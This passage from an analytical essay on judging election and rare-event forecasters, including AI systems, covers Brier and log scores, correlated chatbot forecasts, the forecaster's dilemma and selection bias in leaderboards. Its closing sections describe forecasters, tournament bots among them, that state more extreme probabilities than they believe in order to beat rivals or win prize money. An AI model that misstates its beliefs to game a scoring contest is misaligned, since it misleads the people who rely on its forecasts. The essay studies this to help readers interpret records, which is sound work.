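| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | 0.005 | about 50% |
| Split Ticket | 92–93% | 0.006 | below 79% |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | 52–64% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | 52–64% |

(The Senate ranges for VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ follow from the range of Brier scores that Morris reports for them.)

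The House ranking necessarily runs from the most confident forecaster to the least. The Brier score for an event that happens is (1 − p)², so the forecaster who gave it the highest probability p always scores best. If Republicans had kept the Senate, *The Economist* would have come first and Silver Bulletin last, with a score of 0.67.

A forecaster can therefore rank first even if its probability was wrong. If the Democrats' true chance of winning the House was 92%, FiftyPlusOne was overconfident by six points but still had a 92% chance of topping this table. Morris concedes that very small differences in modelling could have put any of these outlets first. The House outcome provides little evidence, since it was only 1.17 times as probable on FiftyPlusOne's forecast as on Decision Desk HQ's. Forecasts differed more on the Senate, where the outcome was about 1.6 times as probable on Silver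 Bulletin's forecast as on *The Economist*'s.

First place also depends on which forecasters the table includes. *US midterm elections 2026* (2026), by the polling company Focaldata, gave the Democrats a 99% chance in the House and 67% in the Senate. Its House forecast would have narrowly beaten FiftyPlusOne's 98%, though FiftyPlusOne's own election-day post, by Morris and Marriner, also had 99%. On the Senate, the data scientist Thomas Miller was slightly more confident than Silver Bulletin. Three days before the election, Tully's *New from top data scientist's (non-AI) Senate model* (2026) reported that Miller's model gave Republicans a one-in-six chance of keeping control.

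Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. It beat Polymarket on all 95 days for the Senate and 93 for the House. These daily comparisons all depend on one result in each chamber. FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats better odds than Kalshi did every day, so their win put it ahead on all 95 days. If they had lost the Senate, the same forecasts would have lost to Kalshi on all 95 days. The early lead shows that FiftyPlusOne did not just follow the markets, but a site that leaned too far towards the Democrats all summer would have had the same record.

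The post also gives averages from late May, before the model was public. Morris (2026) launched the model on 3 August in *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic*, giving Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate.

Older track records also look larger when each day's forecast is counted separately. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) discusses a graph that assessed FiveThirtyEight's calibration on hundreds of thousands of predictions. The graph counted every race once for each date with a forecast, but there were far fewer races than predictions, and they took place in only a few election years.

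A series of daily forecasts allows one check without further elections. If a forecaster can foresee that its probability will rise next week, it should raise the probability today. Changes in a sound forecast should therefore be unpredictable, as Gelman and colleagues explain, and on average its movement should match the fall in uncertainty. For a forecast that starts at p, the expected sum of the squared changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, is p(1 − p), or about 0.25 for a Senate forecast that starts at 55%. A probability that jumped between 45% and 65% every day would exceed this within a week, a good reason to suspect that the forecaster was overreacting to the news. This check does not show whether a steady 79% should have been a steady 65%.

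Morris's one outright error is to write that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have a Brier score of 0. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts score above 0 when the events themselves are uncertain. If 79% was exactly the right probability for the Senate, FiftyPlusOne's expected score was 0.79 × 0.21, or 0.166. It scored 0.043 because the more likely outcome occurred, and it would have scored about 0.62 otherwise.

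The individual races contain more information than the two chamber results, but they show less clearly which forecaster did best. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the newspaper ranked the site first on individual races over the whole campaign, but that the prediction markets were ahead in the final days. Even FiftyPlusOne's lead on individual races is hard to interpret, because Democrats did well everywhere that year, and a general lean towards them would have improved its forecasts in many races at once.

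### Ten chatbots and the same polls

None of the forecasters in the table is a language model, but a political blogger, Wheeler (2026), informally tested ten chatbots on the midterms in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, published on 19 October. He told the chatbots, which included Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, and then say who would win. All ten picked the Democrats to win both chambers.

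He then asked again but told them to ignore polls, markets and forecasting sites and to reason from history and the electoral map. All ten still forecast a Democratic House, with probabilities from 68% to 92%. Six changed their Senate forecast to Republican, with probabilities from 55% to 65%, and only Claude, Kimi, Mistral and Qwen still forecast a Democratic Senate. With the data, Wheeler puts the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate at 62% to 65%.

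The unanimous answers were right, and the data evidently helped. In the Senate, if the six that switched had not done so, their Brier scores would have been between 0.30 and 0.42, against 0.12 to 0.14 for a forecast of 62% to 65%. But the matching answers came from the same sources, so they should not be counted as ten separate confirmations. By the formula for correlated races, if the errors of any two chatbots have a correlation of 0.9, ten chatbots are worth 1.1 independent forecasters. An official who finds that several AI systems agree may have learned only the betting markets' odds.

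The second round is better evidence of the chatbots' own judgment, though it was not well controlled. Perplexity searched the web anyway and found the current numbers, while Meta's chatbot used the 2024 Senate map. Each system also gave only one set of answers, so some of the split may be due to chance.

Human forecasters also share sources. In *US midterms 2026*, Fisher (2026) observes that the poll-based forecasts and the prediction markets all draw, directly or indirectly, on opinion polls and past elections. In *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms*, Scott (2026) reports that all 12 House forecasts in a special issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics* favoured the Democrats, while most of the issue's forecasters expected a narrow Republican win in the Senate. The chatbots without polls showed the same pattern. The methods in the special issue ranged from economic models and betting markets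 to AI "synthetic personas", or simulated people.

AI also contributed to ElectIt, a forecast by three political scientists that gave Republicans about a 5% chance of keeping the House. Ebanks (2026) writes in *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote all the code for the website. But the probabilities came from a statistical model the three had already developed, so ElectIt's success is not evidence that Claude can forecast elections.

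### Whether anyone can validate an election forecast

The mathematician Jay Daigle (2024) accepts the estimate of nearly a century but rejects the standard behind it. In *Election predictions can't be proven*, he argues that science needs a high standard because later research builds on its results, but that most decisions can't wait for that much certainty. For example, an investor who waits to learn which companies succeed will invest too late. One can also look at a forecaster's record on congressional races and at the assumptions in the model.

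Daigle is right that failing to reach the 5% level is no reason to ignore a forecast. An official who must plan for one Senate or the other can sensibly start from 79%. But lowering the threshold adds no evidence about who will win. If presidential results reveal little, trust in the forecast has to rest mostly on the congressional record and the model's assumptions. Grimmer and colleagues say that carrying over a record from congressional races takes strong assumptions, and that theoretical criticism can eliminate implausible methods but seldom settles a dispute between serious ones. Daigle's argument therefore justifies using a forecast but gives little help in choosing between 79% and 65%.

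The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has built election models for *The Economist*, largely agrees with the sceptics about ranking forecasters. Gelman (2024), in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, makes an exception for extreme overconfidence. Before the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 30% chance, *The New York Times* gave him 15%, and some forecasts gave Hillary Clinton 99%, leaving Trump 1%. Trump's victory was twice as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the newspaper's, which is only weak evidence that FiveThirtyEight's was better. But it was 30 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under those that gave him 1%, so a single election was enough to discredit them. However, an overconfident forecaster goes undetected as long as the favourites keep winning.

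Gelman also thinks that models are useful even when nobody can rank them. He estimates that a ten-point change in a candidate's chance of winning corresponds to a shift of only about 0.4 points in the national vote, well within the error of any poll. Readers who know this will react less to each new poll. Models also help political scientists study why vote shares in presidential elections are predictable to within a few points, which can be true even when the winner is hard to predict.

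Vote shares are a much better test than winners. Gelman and colleagues point out that the winner is easy to predict in a landslide and close to random in a near-tie, so a correct call is weak evidence of skill in either case, while the error in the vote share is informative in both. But it is difficult to convert a forecast vote share into a probability of winning, which also depends on the forecast's standard deviation. In their example, Biden is forecast to get 54% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and needs 51.7% to win the electoral college. That puts him 1.15 standard deviations above the threshold, with an 87.5% chance of winning. If the standard deviation were 3 points, his chance would be only about 78%.

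So a test of the probability has to test the standard deviation too. If the errors follow a normal distribution, telling a standard deviation of 2 from one of 3 using vote shares takes about 18 elections, at the 5% level with 80% power. Eighteen presidential elections take 72 years. If the forecast were the same each time and we knew only who won, the test would take about 85 elections. The existing record is too short to settle which forecasting approach is best. Grimmer and colleagues found that from 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the vote share by an average of 0.9 points, and forecasts based on the economy and incumbency missed it by 1.0.

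Forecasters can find some faults in a model before anyone votes. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's model implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the presidency. Gelman and colleagues thought this absurd, since a Republican who wins California has almost certainly won a landslide, and they inferred that the model's correlations between states were too low. Their own model at one point gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which seemed too high to them, and when they investigated they found bugs in the code. Such checks can show that a model treats related races as too independent, but a model that passes them may still give wrong probabilities.

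In the most substantial reply, *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) tested models on 14,710 congressional district elections from 1954 to 2020, always using elections that the model had not been fitted to. Older models failed badly, because results that should have occurred once in 10,000 elections under those models happened almost every year. In 2006, for example, a Texas district that the Republican Tom DeLay used to win by 35 points or more elected a Democrat, after DeLay resigned too late for his party to replace him on the ballot.

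Their new model allows for such surprises by using a distribution with fatter tails. It also adds a national swing, a random amount that moves every district in an election the same way, so the model no longer treats districts as independent. Ebanks and colleagues report that it is well calibrated. ElectIt is the public version, and Ebanks, Katz and King (2026) tell readers to judge it the same way, over many events together rather than by any one election.

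Analysts can test election probabilities at least in part. Thousands of districts are enough to show how large local surprises are, because the local part of a result is roughly independent from one district to the next. But the test requires a fixed procedure that an analyst can rerun on old elections with the results held back. A language model trained on text about those elections can't be tested in the same way.

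Control of a chamber depends much more on the national swing, and the 14,710 results include only 34 national swings, one per election. A standard deviation estimated from 34 draws is typically off by about 12%. That is precise enough to reject a model with no national swing, but not to choose among the leading forecasts of 2026. If the swing were the only source of uncertainty, raising its standard deviation by 12% would lower a 79% chance of winning to 76%, and that 3-point drop is as large as the gap between FiftyPlusOne and Polymarket on the Senate.

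## What forecasts of rare events can and cannot show

Most questions about coups, wars and pandemics end with nothing happening, so an AI's record on them consists mostly of low probabilities for events that did not occur.

### A record in which nothing happened

Suppose an AI gives a 1% probability to each of 50 independent crises, and none occurs. If the true risk of each was 1%, the chance that none would occur was 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. If the true risk was 3%, the chance was 0.22, and if it was 0.2%, the chance was 0.90. This result is therefore only 2.8 times as probable if the AI was right as if the risk was 3%, and it is more probable still if the risk was 0.2%.

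When a rare event doesn't happen, that single result is almost no evidence of which forecaster is better. On the coup question in the five-question record, the AI's forecast was 3% and the market's was 6%, so the absence of a coup was 1.03 times as probable on the AI's forecast. In a real case, Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. If no treaty comes, that outcome will have been 1.01 times as probable on FutureSearch's forecast. It would take about 246 questions with these same forecasts, and no event on any of them, for the evidence to favour FutureSearch's system by a factor of 20.

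A quiet record does put a ceiling on the risk. The usual ceiling is the risk q at which n questions would have had only a 5% chance of staying quiet:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 questions the ceiling is about 6%, six times the AI's forecast of 1%. This is still of some use to a ministry that evacuates its staff at 10%, because if each crisis had really had a 10% chance, the probability that none of the 50 would happen was only 0.5%.

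Lowering the upper limit on the risk to 1% takes 300 questions in which the event never happens. But an AI whose 1% forecasts are exactly right will seldom have such a record, because 300 questions with a 1% risk each have a 95% chance of including at least one event. The expected number is three, and three events in 300 questions are compatible with any risk from about 0.3% to 2.6%. For forecasts of 0.1%, it takes 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

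The ceiling also applies only to the average risk. If one of the 50 countries had a 50% chance of a crisis and the others 0.2% each, there would still be a 45% chance that none of them had a crisis.

Real crises are not independent, which makes a quiet record even weaker evidence. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, each of 50 countries has a 0.2% risk of a coup, and in the tenth a global shock raises the risk to 8.2%. The average risk is 1%, and the chance of a year with no coups is 82%. If the shock raises the risk to 28.2% instead, the average is 3%, but the chance of a year with no coups is still 81%. One quiet year therefore can't distinguish an average risk of 1% from one of 3%, even with 50 countries.

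### Scores near 0 and 1

When a rare event has a true risk of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the forecaster's expected Brier score. Saying that a fair coin has a 50.9% chance of landing heads adds the same amount, even though that error would hardly matter to anyone and the first understates a danger tenfold. The log score penalizes the first error much more heavily, with an expected penalty of 0.014, the same as for giving the coin a 58% chance of heads.

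The drawback, as with the coup question, is that one event can dominate a log score. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 2.3 points higher than one who said 0.1%. If it does not happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores only 0.009 points higher, so it would take about 254 such questions to offset one event.

Mistakes in recording outcomes also matter more when events are rare. Paleka and colleagues show that if some recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster can improve its expected log score by keeping its probabilities away from 0 and 1, whatever it believes. They cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that researchers resolved with an AI search tool. At a rate of 1%, events with a true risk of 0.1% will be recorded as having happened about 1.1% of the time, nearly always by mistake. In a record of 300 such questions, about three events will be wrongly marked as having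 happened. A forecaster would then get the best expected score by giving a probability of 1.1%, not the true 0.1%.

When a benchmark averages rare and ordinary questions together, the ordinary ones largely determine the ranking. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always states the base rate expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but states the base rate on the others averages 0.125. One who states the base rate on the rare events but lowers the score on the 50% questions to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and so ranks higher. If the rare events were epidemics and the other questions were about football matches, a health ministry would want the forecaster who predicted the epidemics, despite the lower ranking.

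According to the paper, no skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of each kind of question, this is true for events with a base rate of up to about 1%, because telling 40% from 60% improves the score by 0.01 per question, while perfect foresight of a 1% event improves it by 0.0099. Reporting the rare questions separately, next to the score of someone who always states the base rate, avoids the problem.

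Calibration can also mislead. In another of the paper's examples, 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five favourites wins, which is 20% of that group, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated despite giving the winner ten times the probability that the first forecaster did. No result could have matched the 10% forecasts, because either none of the five favourites or one of them would win, making the frequency 0% or 20%.

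### The Millennium Prize forecast

Forecasters get much more attention when an event they called unlikely happens than when it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

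The event happened within months. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that these equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The Riemann proof doesn't count as a second miss, even though it is the more famous of the two, because the first proof had already resolved the question.

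Alexander does not quote the question or link to the forecasts. The wording matters, because forecasters gave very different answers to questions that sound alike:

- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey, asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP (2025) collected the answers in August and September 2025 from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give the median expert's probability for 2040 as 60%.
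- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters gave 26.5% to this happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035.
- Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a prediction market, stood at 27% in May 2026. Its title gives a deadline of the end of 2028, but the market closes a year earlier.

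The Riemann proof clearly meets the panel's standard of substantial assistance. Under Metaculus's wording, neither proof counts until a journal publishes it, and even then someone must decide whether the AI operated independently. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who did not contribute as subject experts. If the 5% forecasts answered a question like Metaculus's, they may not have been wrong.

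Suppose, though, that the question was only whether AI would solve one of the problems in 2026, and it did. A rival who had said 30% gave this outcome six times the probability, so it favours the rival by a factor of 6. That is some evidence for the rival's forecast, but it is far from proof that the 5% was unreasonable. Among twenty independent events that each have a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens. If a forecaster gave 5% to a hundred independent events and none happened, that would suggest the forecasts were too high, since the chance of this would be only 0.6% if they were right.

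The rival's other forecasts matter just as much. Each time the rival gives an event a 30% chance, the first forecaster gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen, the outcome favours the first forecaster by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Six such outcomes are enough to cancel the factor of 6.

Manifold's 27% covered a longer period than the 5% forecasts, so they disagreed less than it appears. If the risk was steady from May 2026, 27% by the end of 2027 implies about 12% by the end of 2026, and 27% by the end of 2028 implies about 8%. Either way, the outcome favours the market over the 5% forecasters by a factor of about 2. On the same assumption of steady risk, the panel's 60% by 2040 implies only about 7% by the end of 2026. Forecasters can therefore give very different probabilities for a technology and still nearly agree about the current year.

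### Repeated misses in one direction

Alexander's broader criticism is that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A consistent bias would be much more serious than one surprise. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects examples. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd gave a 7% probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027.

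If a forecaster's medians are sound, each outcome is equally likely to land above or below its median. The chance that five medians all turn out too low would then be 1 in 32 if the outcomes were independent. But forecasts made at the same time about AI progress share most of their errors, since a single unexpected advance in training methods could make them all too low. If the errors on ten benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, ten misses count as about 1.8 independent ones, by the formula used for election races.

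Misses in successive years are much stronger evidence, even though they concern the same subject. A forecaster who has seen last year's result should already have corrected for it, so the next outcome should again be equally likely to fall above or below the median. The probabilities therefore multiply, and a sound forecaster would have only a 1-in-32 chance of giving five annual medians in a row that were all too low. The 5% forecast from summer 2026 is more troubling than it would be alone because the forecasters had by then seen AI exceed many earlier forecasts.

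The evidence that forecasts of AI progress consistently miss is mixed, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Some forecasters overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

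A list compiled after the surprises also tends to leave out forecasts that nobody remembers. For example, Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* covered the period before July 2025. Its 75 forecasters gave this a 0.8% chance, and no AI solved one. A fair test of bias would use questions chosen before any resolved. From the present evidence, I think that forecasts of AI's technical abilities have mostly been too low, especially in mathematics, and that an official should adjust them upwards. But the size of the adjustment is uncertain, and the misses are weak evidence about the same forecasters' numbers for coups or epidemics.

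### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that occurred makes this selection problem much worse. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging this way can make a deliberately bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, another always forecast the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a large exaggeration.

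| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist ranks last by a wide margin when all outcomes are scored, but first when only the highest 5% are. Using full probability distributions and a proper score did not help, because even a proper score becomes improper when cases are selected by their outcome. The reversal disappeared when the predictable part of the outcome was large compared with the noise. The dilemma is therefore most severe for events that are hard to foresee, including most political crises.

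The same thing happens with the 50 crises. Suppose one occurs, and an alarmist had given each a probability of 50%. The alarmist's Brier score on that crisis is 0.25 and the AI's is 0.98, but over all 50 questions the alarmist still scores 0.25 while the AI scores 0.02. A newspaper looking for who had "seen it coming" would pick the alarmist, and one such call can make a forecaster famous.

Forecasters who expect to be judged only after a disaster have a strong reason to overstate the risk. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Three years later the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld the official's conviction, with a shorter sentence. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about incentives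 and gives the example of a shop manager who asks whether the demand forecast was too low when strawberries run out by midday. On such days the forecast was nearly always too low, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the year.

Some scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes remain proper, but Lerch and colleagues found that they add little statistical power and that they fail when the sample contains few or no extreme events. The forecaster who gave such events the smaller probability then wins automatically. Likewise, on the 50 quiet crises, an AI that forecast 0% every time beats one that forecast 1%, under either the Brier or the log score.

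The remedy is to score every case, including warnings that no event followed and cases where the forecaster gave a low probability. This requires a list of questions fixed in advance, with a probability for each. If an AI publishes only its warnings, nobody can tell afterwards whether it gave a country it didn't mention a probability of 0.1% or 5%, or made no forecast for it. Lerch and colleagues add that cases can safely be grouped by forecast, but not by outcome. For example, an evaluator can check how often events followed a forecast of 20%, but checking what the AI said before each disaster brings the bias back.

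Suppose an AI makes 1,000 independent forecasts of coups, giving 20% in 40 cases, which we count as warnings, and 0.5% in the other 960. If its probabilities are right, about 8 coups will follow the warnings and about 5 will follow the low forecasts. More than a third of all coups will then come without a warning, even though the AI has made no mistake. If 15 coups follow the low forecasts instead, the rate in those cases is about 1.6% rather than 0.5%, and luck is a very unlikely explanation. Someone who checked only the 40 warnings would find the expected 8 coups and miss the error.

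## How the choice of which forecasters to publicize distorts their records

Officials usually hear about an AI forecaster because it won a contest, made a startling call or earned a fortune. A record that brought a system to their attention can be almost worthless as evidence of its reliability, even if the same record would be fairly good evidence for a system named in advance.

### The best of many systems

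Suppose that twenty companies each build an AI forecaster, and each system answers five questions of its own, with the same forecasts and market prices as in the five-question record. If the market's prices are exactly right, each system has a 6.8% chance of beating the market on all five. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.068)²⁰ = 0.76.

If all twenty systems are as good as they claim, meaning that their probabilities are exactly right, each has a 17.1% chance of a perfect record, and there is a 98% chance that at least one achieves it. News that some AI beat the market on all five questions is therefore only 1.3 times as likely if all twenty are as good as they claim as it is if none is. For a single system named before the questions resolved, the same record is 2.5 times as likely if the system is as good as it claims as it is if the system is not.

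Counting the perfect records among all twenty systems can even reverse the evidence. If all twenty were as good as they claim, we would expect 3.4 perfect records. The chance of exactly one is 10% if they are all that good and 36% if none beats the market, so a single perfect record favours the second possibility by nearly 4 to 1. There may still be one good system among nineteen ordinary ones. In that case, a system with the only perfect record has a 13% chance of being the good one, up from 5% before the results.

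Scoring forecasters on more questions reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. David Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with many entrants of varying accuracy. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate forecaster usually scored better. But when the field included some very accurate forecasters, the winner was usually not one of them.

Suppose 50 independent events each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster misses the true probability by d on every question, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors raise (worsen) the score by d² on average, but they also make it vary by chance, with a standard deviation of d/√50. A forecaster with errors of 0.18 has only about a 10% chance of beating the perfect one. Among 100 such forecasters whose errors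 are independent, however, the best score beats the perfect forecaster's by 0.031 on average. Among 100 more accurate forecasters, with errors of 0.05, the best score beats it by only 0.015 on average. If 100 of each competed, the winner would most likely come from the less accurate group. Real forecasters read the same news and share many of their errors, so the effect is weaker in practice.

### Choosing the questions, the measure or the period

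A single system can also have several records, and its maker can publicize the best one. In the spring 2026 tournament for bots, Metaculus ranked 173 entries by total score. FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 of the 297 questions and came 41st, but its average score per question would have put it in the top five. Metaculus uses totals because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions.

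Adjusting one forecaster's probabilities but not another's can also distort a comparison. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, discusses a system called 539 that its developers presented as better than a human crowd. On 177 past questions, the crowd's Brier score of 0.0952 was better than the system's 0.0999. The developers then recalibrated the system's probabilities with a statistical formula, which improved its score to 0.0934, but they did not recalibrate the crowd's. Another researcher reported informally that the result did not hold up on different questions.

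Election forecasters have even more measures to choose from. Morris ranked his site's probabilities for individual races in the 2026 midterms first for the House and second for the Senate. He also called the site the most accurate for both chambers on vote shares and chamber control. He emphasized forecasts from early autumn over those from the final days, when the markets did better on individual races. He reported all of this openly, and early forecasts may well matter more to readers. Still, if eight equally good forecasters competed on six independent measures, each would have a 55% chance of coming first on at least one. Real measures overlap, which lowers that chance.

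How good a forecaster looks can depend on when someone reads the leaderboard. ForecastBench converts Brier scores on market questions into an index where higher is better, and the conversion depends on how hard the whole pool of questions has been. According to *The Copier Line*, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts and the outcomes had not changed. An AI system from the company Cassi stood at 76.6 in August, above the superforecasters' index for that month but below their index for April.

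### Trials that nobody reports

A developer can run many versions of a system and mention only the one that worked. In the spring tournament, Metaculus entered eleven bots that used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Their scores were close enough that noise could explain all the differences. Metaculus published the comparison, but a company that ran the same test privately might announce that it had found the best search tool.

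If eleven versions are equally good and their luck is independent, the expected top score is 1.6 standard errors above the group's average. The leading bots in the spring tournament had standard errors of about 2 points per question, so that lead would be about 3 points, more than half the gap between the average scores of the first and tenth bots. But versions built on the same model share most of their luck, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected lead shrinks to about 1 point.

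How reliable the AI polling company Aaru seems depends on which of its predictions people hear about. Aaru simulates voters instead of interviewing them. Semafor reported in 2024 that the company had come within 371 votes of the result in a New York Democratic primary. Its simulations then wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would narrowly win the presidential election. The method looked remarkable after the primary and useless after the presidential election, but neither result is very informative without a list of all the other races the company simulated.

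Trading profits are a harder case. A founder told Alexander that his AI, made by the company Preseen, had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If every price is fair, no betting strategy changes the account's expected value of $35, so the chance of reaching $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. About 40,000 people would have to try, each risking everything, to have an even chance that one succeeded. There are far fewer AI forecasting companies than that, so if the figures are right, this is unlikely to be just the luckiest of many attempts.

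The founder is the only source for these figures, though, and the calculation depends heavily on the starting balance. If an account began with $1,000, fell to $35 and then grew to $2 million, its owner could truthfully say that $35 had become $2 million. But the upper limit on the probability of doing this by luck would be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 57,000. Later deposits or earlier accounts that went bust would weaken the claim in the same way.

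Even a real profit of this size would mostly show that the AI could find badly priced markets quickly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that trading profit mixes forecasting accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. The founder told Alexander that he could not repeat the profit because his AI had already taken the easy profits and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Results were much worse in an experiment cited by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, where the number of AI traders was known. Six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. These losses show that AI traders are not profitable by default, but they don't refute the founder's claim, because the six were general models without Preseen's research procedure.

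Another founder told Alexander that his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by overall market movements. This result is much easier to get by luck. If chance typically moves such a portfolio's return by 15 percentage points over the period, a company with no skill has about a 5% chance of gaining at least 25 points. Among twenty such companies, there is a 62% chance that at least one could report that gain.

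### Contests that reward exaggeration

Publicizing only the winners also gives forecasters who know about it a reason to misstate their probabilities. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They showed that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, even under a proper scoring rule.

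Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. A rival is equally likely to say 0.6 or 0.8, and the lower Brier score wins. If the forecaster honestly says 0.7, it has a 50% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event happens and the rival said 0.6, or if the event doesn't happen and the rival said 0.8. If it says 0.81, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The exaggeration adds only 0.012 to its expected Brier score. A rival who reasons the same way will go higher still, so competition can make two well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision-maker who knows how much the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it, but an official reading a leaderboard rarely knows this.

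Prizes can strengthen the incentive to take risks even when they are shared. In a 2024 contest for bots, Metaculus divided the money in proportion to the square of each bot's total score. The expected value of a squared score is the mean squared plus the variance, so a more erratic bot can expect to earn more than a steadier one with the same mean. At a mean of 2,000 points, raising the standard deviation from 500 to 1,000 pays as much as raising the mean by about 180 points.

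How much bots exaggerate in practice is unclear. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in autumn 2025, 47% of the 15 best prize-winning bots limited how extreme their probabilities could be, against 29% of the lower half of winners. This suggests that caution helped in a tournament of more than 350 questions, where luck largely averages out and one confident mistake can lower a score sharply. But the survey compared many features of bots, so some would have correlated with high scores by chance. Forecasters are most tempted to exaggerate in a short contest with many entrants, because an honest forecaster has little hope of finishing first.

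People tend to remember forecasters who exaggerated and turned out to be right. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct extreme prediction can be a sign of poor judgment. A forecaster who puts too much weight on weak evidence makes more extreme predictions than a careful one, and so gets more of the rare extreme outcomes right while being less accurate overall. They tested this on economists' predictions in *The Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey from July 2002 to July 2005, counting an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst record. Two laboratory experiments gave similar results.

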